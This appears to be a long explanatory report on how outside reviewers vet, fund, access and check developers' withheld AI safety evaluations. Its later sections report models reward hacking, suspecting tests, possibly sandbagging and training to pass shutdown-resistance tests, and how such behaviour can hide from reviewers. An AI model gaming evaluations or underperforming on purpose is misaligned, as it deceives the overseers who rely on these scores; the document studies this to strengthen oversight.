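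*Security clearance* is a government's judgement, after a background check, that it can trust somebody with secrets. It is the most relevant credential for reviewing hazardous material but the least relevant for other reviews, because a cleared person may know nothing about biology or AI. Governments also usually limit clearance to their own citizens, which would exclude many of the best candidates, and the checks can take months.

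No single qualification is enough. For a withheld biology test, a sensible minimum would be a background check on each person who sees the questions, a proficiency test for the team, and a biologist with laboratory experience relevant to the questions. Accreditation can cover all three once standards for it exist. The attestation should state which of these requirements the reviewers met, so that readers don't have to guess from the organisation's name.

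### Whether vetting admits only insiders

Any vetting system will tend to favour people whom the industry already knows. Evaluators get work through personal networks. California's law requires the working groups that advise on its criteria to include engineers from competing AI companies, along with AI safety experts. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write Brundage's paper, which proposes accreditation, and all three organisations might want accreditation themselves. Developers may also want a say over which individuals get access. People selected in these ways may share the industry's assumptions, including the mistaken ones.

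People whom no one had approved as reviewers have found serious faults in automated systems. The California committee cites ProPublica journalists, who reported in 2016 that COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, rated Black people as more likely to reoffend. In 2020 ordinary users noticed that Twitter's image-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones, which Twitter later confirmed.

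One reply is that access would be even more closed without vetting. Developers won't hand pathogen questions to anyone who asks, and they shouldn't. If there is no agreed way to vet people, a company will show its questions to its own contacts or to nobody. Published criteria at least give outsiders a standard they can try to meet. The think tank interface similarly expects a firm EU requirement for outside assessment to give new organisations the confidence to enter the market.

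Another reply is that open routes can run alongside vetted ones. Speakers at the Stanford workshop called for "safe harbors", legal protection for outsiders who test AI systems in good faith, and pointed to the rewards that software companies pay people who report security flaws. These measures would help outsiders test a model's public behaviour, but they would do much less for a withheld protocol. ProPublica and Twitter's users could see what the systems produced, whereas even a skilled and legally protected outsider can't see a wrong entry in a secret answer key. The objection is therefore strongest in the cases where developers most need vetting.

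The best remedy is probably to select reviewers for skill instead of connections. Organisers could build a proficiency test around something harmless, such as finding errors in a beer-brewing procedure, and let anybody take it. An unknown graduate student who found 19 of 20 planted errors would have a better claim to review a withheld test than a well-known consultant who found nine. The student would still have to pass a security check before seeing any real questions, and a review team would still need a biologist.

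## Independence and conflicts of interest

A reviewer with the skill to find a fault may still have a reason to play it down. A *conflict of interest* is any tie that gives the reviewer something to gain or lose from the conclusion, and it seldom leads to an outright lie. Suppose the reviewer of the 48 laboratory questions notices that the scoring rules counted refusals as wrong answers, and that the model would probably have passed the 60% threshold if it had answered everything. She could defend either calling the score unreliable or listing the refusals among minor suggestions. If she hopes for another contract, the milder wording will probably seem fairer to her, and she may never realize that this hope influenced her judgment.

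Readers can't tell which wording the test deserved, but they can learn about her ties if somebody publishes them.

### Ties that involve money

A reviewer's most familiar tie to a developer is a fee. One test is whether the reviewer would receive the same amount, on the same date, for a damning report. Brundage and colleagues reject payment that depends on the result, but they point out that a flat fee can still bias a reviewer who wants more work. The share of the reviewer's income that comes from the developer therefore matters. Other professions often see a danger when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A reviewer whose whole income came in equal fees from frontier developers would need seven clients to stay under 15% and ten to get down to 10%, which is more than the market can easily supply. Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a higher limit.

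A reviewer paid by the organization under review has a conflict of interest, and the full remedy is for someone else to pay. Otherwise, the attestation should state who paid and what share of the reviewer's income the fee made up. Readers would want to know, for example, that Dominion, which makes Georgia's voting machines, paid for a report that concluded attacks on them were impractical.

Free use of models is a less obvious form of compensation. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens" from them for research and engineering as well as for evaluations (tokens are the units of text by which companies charge for their models). A reviewer needs tokens to carry out the review, but free tokens for its other projects are closer to a donation. The test of independence is whether those projects could continue if the developer stopped providing tokens. A reviewer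 could publish the value of the tokens at list prices and pay for any that the review doesn't need.

Shares in the developer are an easy conflict to identify, because the reviewer gains financially when the company does. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly, but would let other team members hold them if they disclose it. They allow this because many experts hold such shares, former employees of private companies can't easily sell theirs, and a total ban might leave too few reviewers. The paper suggests giving people with recent ties narrow technical jobs under a lead auditor who has none. In the laboratory test, a biologist with shares could check the answer key, where mistakes are fairly clear-cut, but should not decide whether 55% supports the safety conclusion.

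A reviewer's other contracts with the developer can compromise its independence more than the review fee does. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company it audited, and ignored signs of fraud there. A reviewer has a conflict of interest if its organisation sells the developer anything else or makes money from the developer's products. The usual remedy is to bar organisations from combining either activity with the review.

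Unpaid work can create a similar problem. METR prototyped an approach to scaling safeguards as models become more capable, and many developers later adopted policies built on it. If METR judged whether one of those policies was adequate, it would partly be judging its own design, so someone else should make that judgment.

### Ties between people

Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist organisations employ only a few hundred people full time on safety evaluation. Developers recruit from the same small group, so a reviewer may have worked for the developer under review or may later join it. Past jobs are simple to disclose, and a cooling-off period can keep someone off a review of their old employer for a year or two. However, this excludes recent employees, who know where the faults are likely to be.

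A reviewer's hope of a job with the developer is harder to address through disclosure, because the reviewer may not have applied yet. The remedy has to bind the developer, which could promise not to hire anyone from the review team for a set period after the review.

No register records reviewers' friendships, and there is no agreed cooling-off period for them. A fair test is whether the reviewer would dread meeting the people whose work she had criticised. If so, she can step aside, or a colleague who doesn't know them can read the evidence and the draft. Organisations can also rotate which developers their staff review.

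Distance from the company also limits what reviewers learn, because employees tell people they trust things that aren't in the documents. Around the start of October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety staff. Two of them said the company had objected to their contact with outside safety organisations, in one case METR, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*. OpenAI said that all three had mishandled sensitive information and that the decisions had nothing to do with raising concerns. Whoever is right, other staff now have a reason to be guarded with reviewers.

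Critics of METR most often point to shared funders. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, is among those who question METR's independence because of ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and its rules also exclude donations from employees of frontier developers. Those rules still allow donations from investors in a developer. The test of a reviewer's independence is whether any of its funders would profit if the developer, or one of its rivals, did well. Reviewers can publish their donors' names and limit how much they take from each.

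Shared funders can also make reviewers less independent of each other. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation set up by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife, supports METR, and Schmidt himself invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. METR and Goodfire are both assessing OpenAI. The connection is weak and probably harmless, but agreement between two reviewers is weaker evidence if the same person could withhold money from both.

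### FrontierMath and late disclosure

Disclosure is the easiest remedy for a conflict of interest, but it fails if it comes after the result. Epoch AI, a research organisation, announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult and mostly secret mathematics problems, in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 25%, when no earlier model had passed 2%. Epoch acknowledged only around then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

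In January 2025 an anonymous poster on the forum LessWrong complained that mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the contract had prevented disclosure until around the o3 announcement, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on them, and it was preparing a set of problems that OpenAI had not seen.

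In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and got about 10%. Differences in computing, model version and problem selection could all explain the gap from OpenAI's own reported score, and nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the answers. But Epoch was poorly placed to reassure readers because it had kept quiet about its funder, which had also denied contributors the chance to refuse to take part.

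A confidentiality agreement can reasonably cover questions and answers, but it should never cover the existence of the relationship or who is paying, at least once a result is public. METR (2026) sorts information about its funding and its dealings with developers, along with technical secrets, into six levels from public to internally restricted. That is sensible while work is under way, but the reviewer needs to have agreed in advance to disclose the relationship and who is paying when the findings are published.

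### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on changing who pays auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year trial with 473 plants.

The researchers put about half of the plants into a new system and let the rest keep choosing and paying their own auditors. In the new system, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff repeated some of the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

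Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but repeated measurements put the true figure at 59%. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely. Some firms audited plants under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the difference came mainly from the incentives rather than from who did the auditing. Plants in the new system then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters improved.

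The trial changed several things together, so it can't show how much random assignment or the central pool would have achieved alone. The repeated measurements may account for much of the effect. Reviews of AI evaluations could include similar checks for some claims. A second reviewer could regrade a random 96 of the model's 480 answers, and the first reviewer would know in advance that this might happen. Like planted errors in a proficiency test, though, regrading works only for claims that have a right answer.

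Other differences weaken the analogy. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, and the law required them to have audits, whereas frontier developers are few and most accept review voluntarily. A developer that disliked its assigned reviewer could therefore withdraw. Few organisations could review a pathogen test, so a lottery would have few candidates. Auditors in Gujarat often reported false numbers, as was expected in that market. Nobody has found anything like that among AI evaluators, so there may be less bias to remove.

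### Who else could pay

Koivula and Tlaie propose something close to Gujarat's pool. Each large developer would pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would be about $10 million to $50 million at 2025 spending levels. A non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the reviewers, set eligibility rules, and rotate reviewers after a set period with one company. The proposal includes a protected channel for reporting interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate.

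Who chooses the reviewers matters as much as who pays them. If developers contributed to a pool but still picked their own reviewers, a reviewer would have much the same reason to please them. The proposal handles this well, but the money would still come mainly from developers, who share an interest in mild reviews even though they compete. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to convene the founding members and provide the initial funding. Because the Forum is the developers' own association, the non-profit's board would need members whom the industry can't remove.

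Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, regulators and businesses that buy AI for high-stakes work. Insurers have a direct interest in accurate reviews because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Koivula and Tlaie also see a role for insurers, but warn that AI risks may be too widespread for ordinary insurance. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well any alternative works, and recommend none of them. They ask for research and some progress by the end of 2026.

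### The open letter's minimum conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed it on 18 September 2026, six days after Anthropic's head promised embedded evaluators. The Forum is an association of evaluation groups whose founders include METR and Transluce.

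Frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluator's organisation, or have other significant commercial business with it, and evaluators should not accept any reward that depends on their findings. Evaluators should keep editorial control, deciding what their own reports conclude and say, and should disclose and reduce any other conflicts of interest.

Under the remaining conditions, developers should bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them reveal where they disagree. Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and terms. They should have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that continues even if their report is unflattering. They should also have the same access as highly privileged employees.

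The signatories don't object to a flat fee from the developer, whereas Brundage and colleagues want to move away from direct payment altogether. The letter has no specific rule on shares that individual evaluators own or jobs they take later, and leaves both to the general duty to disclose and reduce conflicts. Several signatories run evaluation organisations that get part of their income from work paid for by developers, which may or may not have influenced their position.

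METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* sets a stricter rule on fees, since METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a looser arrangement, the company's first for embedded evaluators, in which it pays the consulting firm Accenture directly. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, and either may also work with others. Anthropic says that pooled or government money should eventually replace its payments, as it proposed in June, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*.

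Accenture easily passes the test on share of income. Even if it received all of Anthropic's $1 billion as fees, it would earn about $200 million a year from them, or roughly 0.3% of its annual revenue of about $70 billion. But the two companies announced a multi-year partnership in December 2025, under which some 30,000 Accenture staff were to train on Claude, Anthropic's model, and help clients adopt it. That looks very much like the "other significant commercial business" that the signatories want to rule out, since a harsh report on Claude could make it harder for Accenture's consultants to sell their services. Anthropic was also negotiating with METR about embedded work that METR would pay for itself, which would be a useful check on Accenture's work.

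### OpenAI's approach to Goodfire

In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its first four embedded assessors. The technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had explored buying the company that summer for more than $5 billion. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese summary of that report, adds that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman took part in the discussions. Goodfire's managers reportedly thought they could create more value by staying independent and selling to several developers.

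Goodfire passes the letter's ownership test because no developer controls it. However, Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, owns a small stake. *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (Silicon Valley Daily, 2025) lists Anthropic among the investors, and IT之家 reports that it contributed $1 million to that round. If so small a stake had any effect, it would make Goodfire harsher on OpenAI.

The possibility of a later sale is a bigger worry. Goodfire was worth $1.25 billion at its February 2026 funding round, according to Silicon Valley Daily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026). If the reported price is right, its owners know that OpenAI has valued it at four times as much. A company in that position is like a reviewer with a job offer and shares from the firm under review, and has a strong reason not to offend that firm. Goodfire also wants developers as customers, so it has trouble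 meeting the condition on other business.

None of this suggests that Goodfire's researchers will hold anything back, and their work may not be a review in the sense used here. ITPro reports that OpenAI's own researchers are the "primary audience", although Goodfire will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. If so, Goodfire is providing supplementation. A company that wants help has good reason to want honest results, so the conflict does little harm unless OpenAI presents the work as verification. If Goodfire were to sign an attestation, both companies ought first to disclose any talks about a sale and rule out new ones until well after the review.

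### Depending on the next invitation

A reviewer who takes no fee still needs access to the developer's models. Brundage and colleagues, among them several METR staff, acknowledge that reviewers may feel pressure to avoid findings that would put future access at risk. The test of independence is who decides whether the reviewer sees the next model, and at present the developer nearly always does.

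Even so, there is a good case that METR is independent. Donors fund its salaries, and they would probably admire it for fighting with a developer. It can also test released models without anyone's permission, as it has done with models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Qwen. It has not yet lost access because of its criticism. For example, OpenAI invited METR back in November 2026, after METR had found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system.

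If a developer cuts off METR's access, METR can still run separate tests on released models, but it can't review a withheld protocol. Developers therefore have the most leverage over this kind of work. Donors may also support a group partly because it can see what others can't, which would give it another reason to protect its access. Developers have invited METR back, which is mildly reassuring, but outsiders can't tell whether it softened any criticism.

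The developer's choice of reviewer can bias the outcome even if every reviewer gives an honest opinion. Suppose that, of ten honest experts, six would call the laboratory test's score unreliable because of the refusals and four would accept it. A developer that knows the experts' earlier work can invite one of the four, who would sincerely sign an attestation that most of the ten would refuse to sign. If an outside body drew the reviewer by lot from the ten, the developer would have a 40% chance of approval.

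A body that refuses fees still depends on the developer's goodwill, so it is more independent than a paid reviewer but not fully independent. Letting a third party choose the reviewer would help most, but a developer could do a good deal on its own. It could promise access to several models in advance, so that one unfavorable report doesn't end the relationship, and it could publish its reasons if it drops a reviewer. The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories want protection from retaliation in general, but the safeguards they name are against lawsuits and loss of funding. Those safeguards wouldn't help a reviewer whom the developer didn't ask again.

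## Agreeing on access and confidentiality

After a developer invites a reviewer, they negotiate what she may see and what she must keep secret. These terms determine which faults she can find. If the developer gives her the 48 laboratory questions and the answer key without the transcripts, she can check every answer in the key but won't learn that the model refused a quarter of the questions.

OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire are a good example because many of their terms are public. Of the four, Transluce's review of OpenAI's alignment evaluations is the closest to a review of a withheld protocol. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. Transluce staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks and judge how well the evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking, in which a model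 gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. The work was due to begin in early December, so there are no results yet.

Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, compared the four agreements. *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* (UA.News) has more detail on Apollo's agreement. A dash in the table marks a term that Mother Jones leaves out.

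| Term | Apollo Research | Transluce | METR | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team size | Six | — | — | — |
| Length | Four months | Six weeks, with a fuller assessment planned for early 2027 | — | — |
| Access | Code, data, training records and model versions relevant to four agreed claims | A handful of models, selected alignment evaluations, transcripts, safety documents | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
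| Employees the reviewer may question | Those OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest others | Researchers OpenAI has approved | — | — |
| Approval of the reviewer's own staff | — | OpenAI screens and approves them | — | — |
| Payment | — | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | None, since METR takes no fee for risk assessments | — |
| Escalation of disputes | — | OpenAI contact, then executives, then a board committee | — | — |

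### Documents, models and transcripts

The reviewer of the laboratory test would want the questions, the answer key, the scoring rules and the protocol as it stood before testing began. She would also want all 480 transcripts, a record of the elicitation methods that staff tried and abandoned, and the version of the model they tested.

Transluce's list is similar. Its staff may read many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. They can query a handful of models, including at least one OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw *chains of thought*, the working notes a model writes before it answers. These notes matter in an alignment evaluation because a model may write in them that it thinks someone is testing it.

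Transluce may review only "select" evaluations, though. If the developer selects them, the reviewer may see only the developer's best work. To prevent this, the developer could give the reviewer a list of all its evaluations at the start and let the reviewer choose from it. A list of titles would reveal very little.

The public terms for Transluce also don't mention training data. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* cites John Steidley of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, who argues that only access to training data can show whether a company trained a model to do well on a test of resistance to being shut down. Leaked answers to the laboratory questions would raise the score and overstate the danger, which is the safer error, but training on the scenarios in an alignment evaluation would make an unsafe model look safe. Apollo's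 agreement does cover relevant training data, so Apollo is better placed than Transluce to notice such training.

### Whose machines

Transluce's staff will work on devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides. Anthropic also issued work laptops to METR's staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This arrangement is sensible for dangerous material because the 48 questions never leave the developer's systems.

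If the developer logs what the reviewer opens and searches for, it may work out which fault she suspects before she has finished looking. The agreement could let only the security team see those logs and forbid its members to discuss them with the people whose work she is reviewing.

She also needs to bring her own software. If she regrades the 480 answers with the developer's grading program and the program has a bug, she will get the same wrong total. Transluce has permission to use some of its own tools and evaluations on the models OpenAI makes available.

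### Time on site

The METR and Redwood Research staff who investigated the Hugging Face break-in at first had only two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. The three investigators had far more material than they could read, and they wrote that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", though they considered the agents' judgment and reliability significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said afterwards that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, and often missed key details. With a longer visit, the three still couldn't have read everything, but they could have checked more of the agents' reports.

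METR had much longer at Anthropic that autumn, when it studied how fast the company was improving its models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked there for about eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, with access to internal data on training and unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR changed its view of what might slow that progress several times during the assessment. If it had left after six days, it would have reported whichever view it held at the time. Even after eleven weeks, it said it had little confidence in its conclusion on that point.

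The laboratory test is small by comparison. At ten minutes each, one person could read all 480 transcripts in 80 hours, or two working weeks. In a two-day visit she could read 96. If the model refused a quarter of the questions, she would see about 24 refusals, which is plenty to notice the pattern. But suppose the most important transcripts were five in which the model remarked that this looked like a test and it had better do badly. A random sample of 96 would miss all five about one time in three.

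### Whom the reviewer may question

The engineer who ran the laboratory test may remember that two colleagues objected to counting refusals as wrong answers, even if nobody wrote the objection down. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots", Boise State Public Radio reported.

Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else gets in touch, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI understandably wants to know who is sharing confidential information, but employees with complaints are the least likely to talk if the company will hear about it. In an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff, and METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees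 unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

Staff may hold back even in conversations that the agreement allows if they think they could lose their jobs for speaking. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to his account, quoted in the Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but not what he had said or when. He pointed out that "talking to METR was my job". He believed that the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

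Balesni took OpenAI's complaint about his contact with outside safety organisations to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three warned that their dismissals were making former colleagues afraid to speak, and urged the company to keep working with outside researchers.

OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. It said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company was no more specific than that. OpenAI also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

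Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't said what information the three mishandled. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI has since invited METR back, though it acknowledged in a footnote that METR's alignment assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can honestly believe that the reviewer is entitled to something while the company believes she isn't. According to the letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before he shared it, so he was apparently deciding for himself what he could share. The agreement should list what staff may tell the reviewer and promise that nobody will be penalized for answering her questions within that list.

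### Refused requests and disputes

A reviewer can't know at the start everything she will need. Transluce may ask for more access during its six weeks, and OpenAI will decide whether to give it. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable.

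The exception for intellectual property is the most worrying of these. Elicitation methods are often trade secrets, so a developer could use a broad exception to withhold them from a reviewer who signed a confidentiality agreement in order to see them. Conflicts between protecting trade secrets and reviewing risks are common. A person familiar with the talks between evaluators and AI companies told Reuters that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. It would be better to show the reviewer the trade secrets and argue later about what she may publish.

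OpenAI's promise not to hide unfavourable data is also hard to enforce, because Apollo can't see what OpenAI holds back, so somebody has to look at the disputed material and decide. Under Transluce's agreement, a dispute goes first to its contact at OpenAI and then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also go to the committee directly. Transluce calls the committee independent, and it is a better judge than the manager who refused the request, but it still belongs to the organisation under review.

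Disputes also need to be settled quickly, because a two-week dispute would use up a third of Transluce's time on site. An agreement could set a deadline of, say, three working days for each answer and extend the review by the length of any delay.

Transluce will report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Such a log is especially useful because readers can match each refusal to the claim it affects. A log for the laboratory test might look like this:

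| Request | Developer's answer | Effect on the review |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 questions and the key | Granted on the first day | The reviewer could check every answer in the key |
| All 480 transcripts | Granted for 96, which the reviewer drew at random | She could estimate the refusal rate but might miss rare events |
| Interview with the engineer who wrote the scoring rules | Granted after two weeks, with a manager present | She learned the official reason for the rules |
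| A version of the model retrained not to refuse | Refused on security grounds | She could not find out how well the model would do if it answered everything |

The developer could truthfully announce that it had granted three of the four requests, but the safety claim depends on the fourth, because the model might pass the 60% threshold if it stopped refusing. A reader should trust the reviewer on the answer key and mostly trust her on the score, but treat the conclusion about risk as unchecked.

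A log of access requests is harder to interpret if it shows no refusals, because the developer may have been generous or the reviewer may have asked only for what she expected to get. She can make the log more informative by including requests she dropped after an informal warning that they would be refused. Publishing the log should also improve access, because the developer knows that readers will see each refusal.

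### "Employee-like" access

In September 2026, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access." Several researchers said in November that the four agreements fell far short of this. Von Arx noted that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two groups seemed to have permission to speak to employees. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI hasn't kept the promise, though he is glad it did this much voluntarily.

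OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking key safety claims. The company added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can request official statements about things they have learned informally.

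How much the missing access matters depends on the purpose of the review. METR is looking for misbehaviour that OpenAI may have missed and can't say in advance where it will turn up, so any restriction could hide it. Someone reviewing the 48 questions could manage with much less access than an employee has, but would still need the Slack channel where the team discussed the test, since anyone who objected to the scoring rules would probably have said so there.

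Anthropic has come closer to the promise. About a month after announcing its arrangement with Accenture, it gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. It also encourages employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture remain off limits, but someone checking a capability test would have little need for them.

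Anthropic is developing a three-tier system for evaluators, and METR is the only one on the top tier. Evaluators on the first tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish, while those on the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. NDTV reports that SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is on the first tier. The part of the programme most like a review of the laboratory test therefore has the most restrictive terms. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish once the review is finished.

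All these companies can still refuse access, but a regulator with legal powers might not have to accept a refusal. A draft EU rule on evaluating general-purpose models would give the European Commission access to model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. In its April 2026 comments on the draft, the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, welcomed this, partly because clear powers would reduce the risk of long legal battles over access.

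### The AEF-1 standard

Mother Jones criticised OpenAI for setting different terms for each assessor. A shared standard would at least let readers compare those terms. The open letter gives the AI Evaluator Forum's own standard, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), as an example. AEF-1 lists conditions that an evaluation should meet and includes a checklist of questions. The conditions include that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator" and that the evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest. METR completed the checklist for its *Frontier Risk Report*, and Transluce will use the standard to describe the conditions it worked under at OpenAI.

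The evaluators fill in the checklist themselves, and Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that several of its questions are too narrow. One question is whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor. An evaluator who left the developer last month or is considering a job offer from it could answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 does nothing to stop developers from influencing evaluators through the prospect of future access.

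Bak-Coleman's best example comes from METR's November assessment of Anthropic. One evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was "No", which was accurate. METR doesn't seem to have hidden the talks, since he cites the disclosures section of METR's own report. But somebody who read only the checklist would have missed them. A question about jobs, consulting and offers within the past four years would close most of this gap, and evaluators could start answering it without waiting for the Forum to revise the standard.

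## Reading a withheld evaluation protocol

Once the terms are agreed, the reviewer of the laboratory test must learn everything from documents, transcripts and people, because she won't rerun the test.

Most of the steps she should follow come from METR's published reviews and from OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which lists common ways a score can mislead. OpenAI wrote the playbook for outsiders who test its models, but the same problems can arise in a developer's own tests.

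### The steps of a desk review

The reviewer starts by comparing the public report with the full protocol, line by line. The typical fault is a missing qualifier. For example, the public report may give the model's score at troubleshooting laboratory work as 55% but omit the detail, included in the protocol, that the model had no web search. The public sentence is true, so she can find the fault only by comparing the two texts.

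Next she checks the questions against the threat, noting which part of a novice's work each of the 48 represents. If 40 concern one stage and none concern the stage where novices usually fail, her list will show the gap. Some questions may have a wrong answer in the key or an ambiguous prompt. Others may use published procedures, so a model could answer them from memory. She can't paste a secret question into a search engine to find out, so she asks its author where it came from. OpenAI faced the problem of published material with ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in well-known published laboratory procedures. For a newer test, it had scientists write up procedures they had used themselves and change several steps of any that came from a publication.

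Elicitation takes longer to examine. The reviewer needs a record of how much computing the testers allowed and a description of the *harness*, the software around a model that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry. The typical fault is stopping too early, when a plot of score against effort is still rising at its right-hand edge. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget for a simulated cyberattack from 10 million tokens to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI advises evaluators to call such a score a lower bound. A flat line is more reassuring. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* includes a plot in which gpt-oss did no better on a biology test when OpenAI pooled the answers from more attempts. This rules out pooling more answers as a way to raise the score, but not other methods.

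She then grades a sample of transcripts by hand before looking at the official grades. If most of her disagreements with the grading program run in one direction, the program is probably biased. She also checks how the model reached its answers. METR first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of its successes came from reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI's playbook.

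A bigger worry in a safety test is *sandbagging*, in which a model does badly on purpose. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that a high score might lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model answered correctly anyway. But a reviewer with only the scores would have missed that, in 52% of the samples with this threat, the model's written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test. None of the samples without the threat showed such signs.

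She counts the transcripts to check that there are 480. Developers drop runs for good reasons, such as a crashed server, and for bad ones. Dropped runs leave gaps in the run numbers, and dropped questions lower the total from one draft to the next. She also needs to read the rule for classifying runs that were kept but required a judgment about how to count them. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gives an extreme example. METR estimated that the model could handle tasks of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, and of more than 270 hours if it counted as success, though METR doesn't consider its test reliable at that length.

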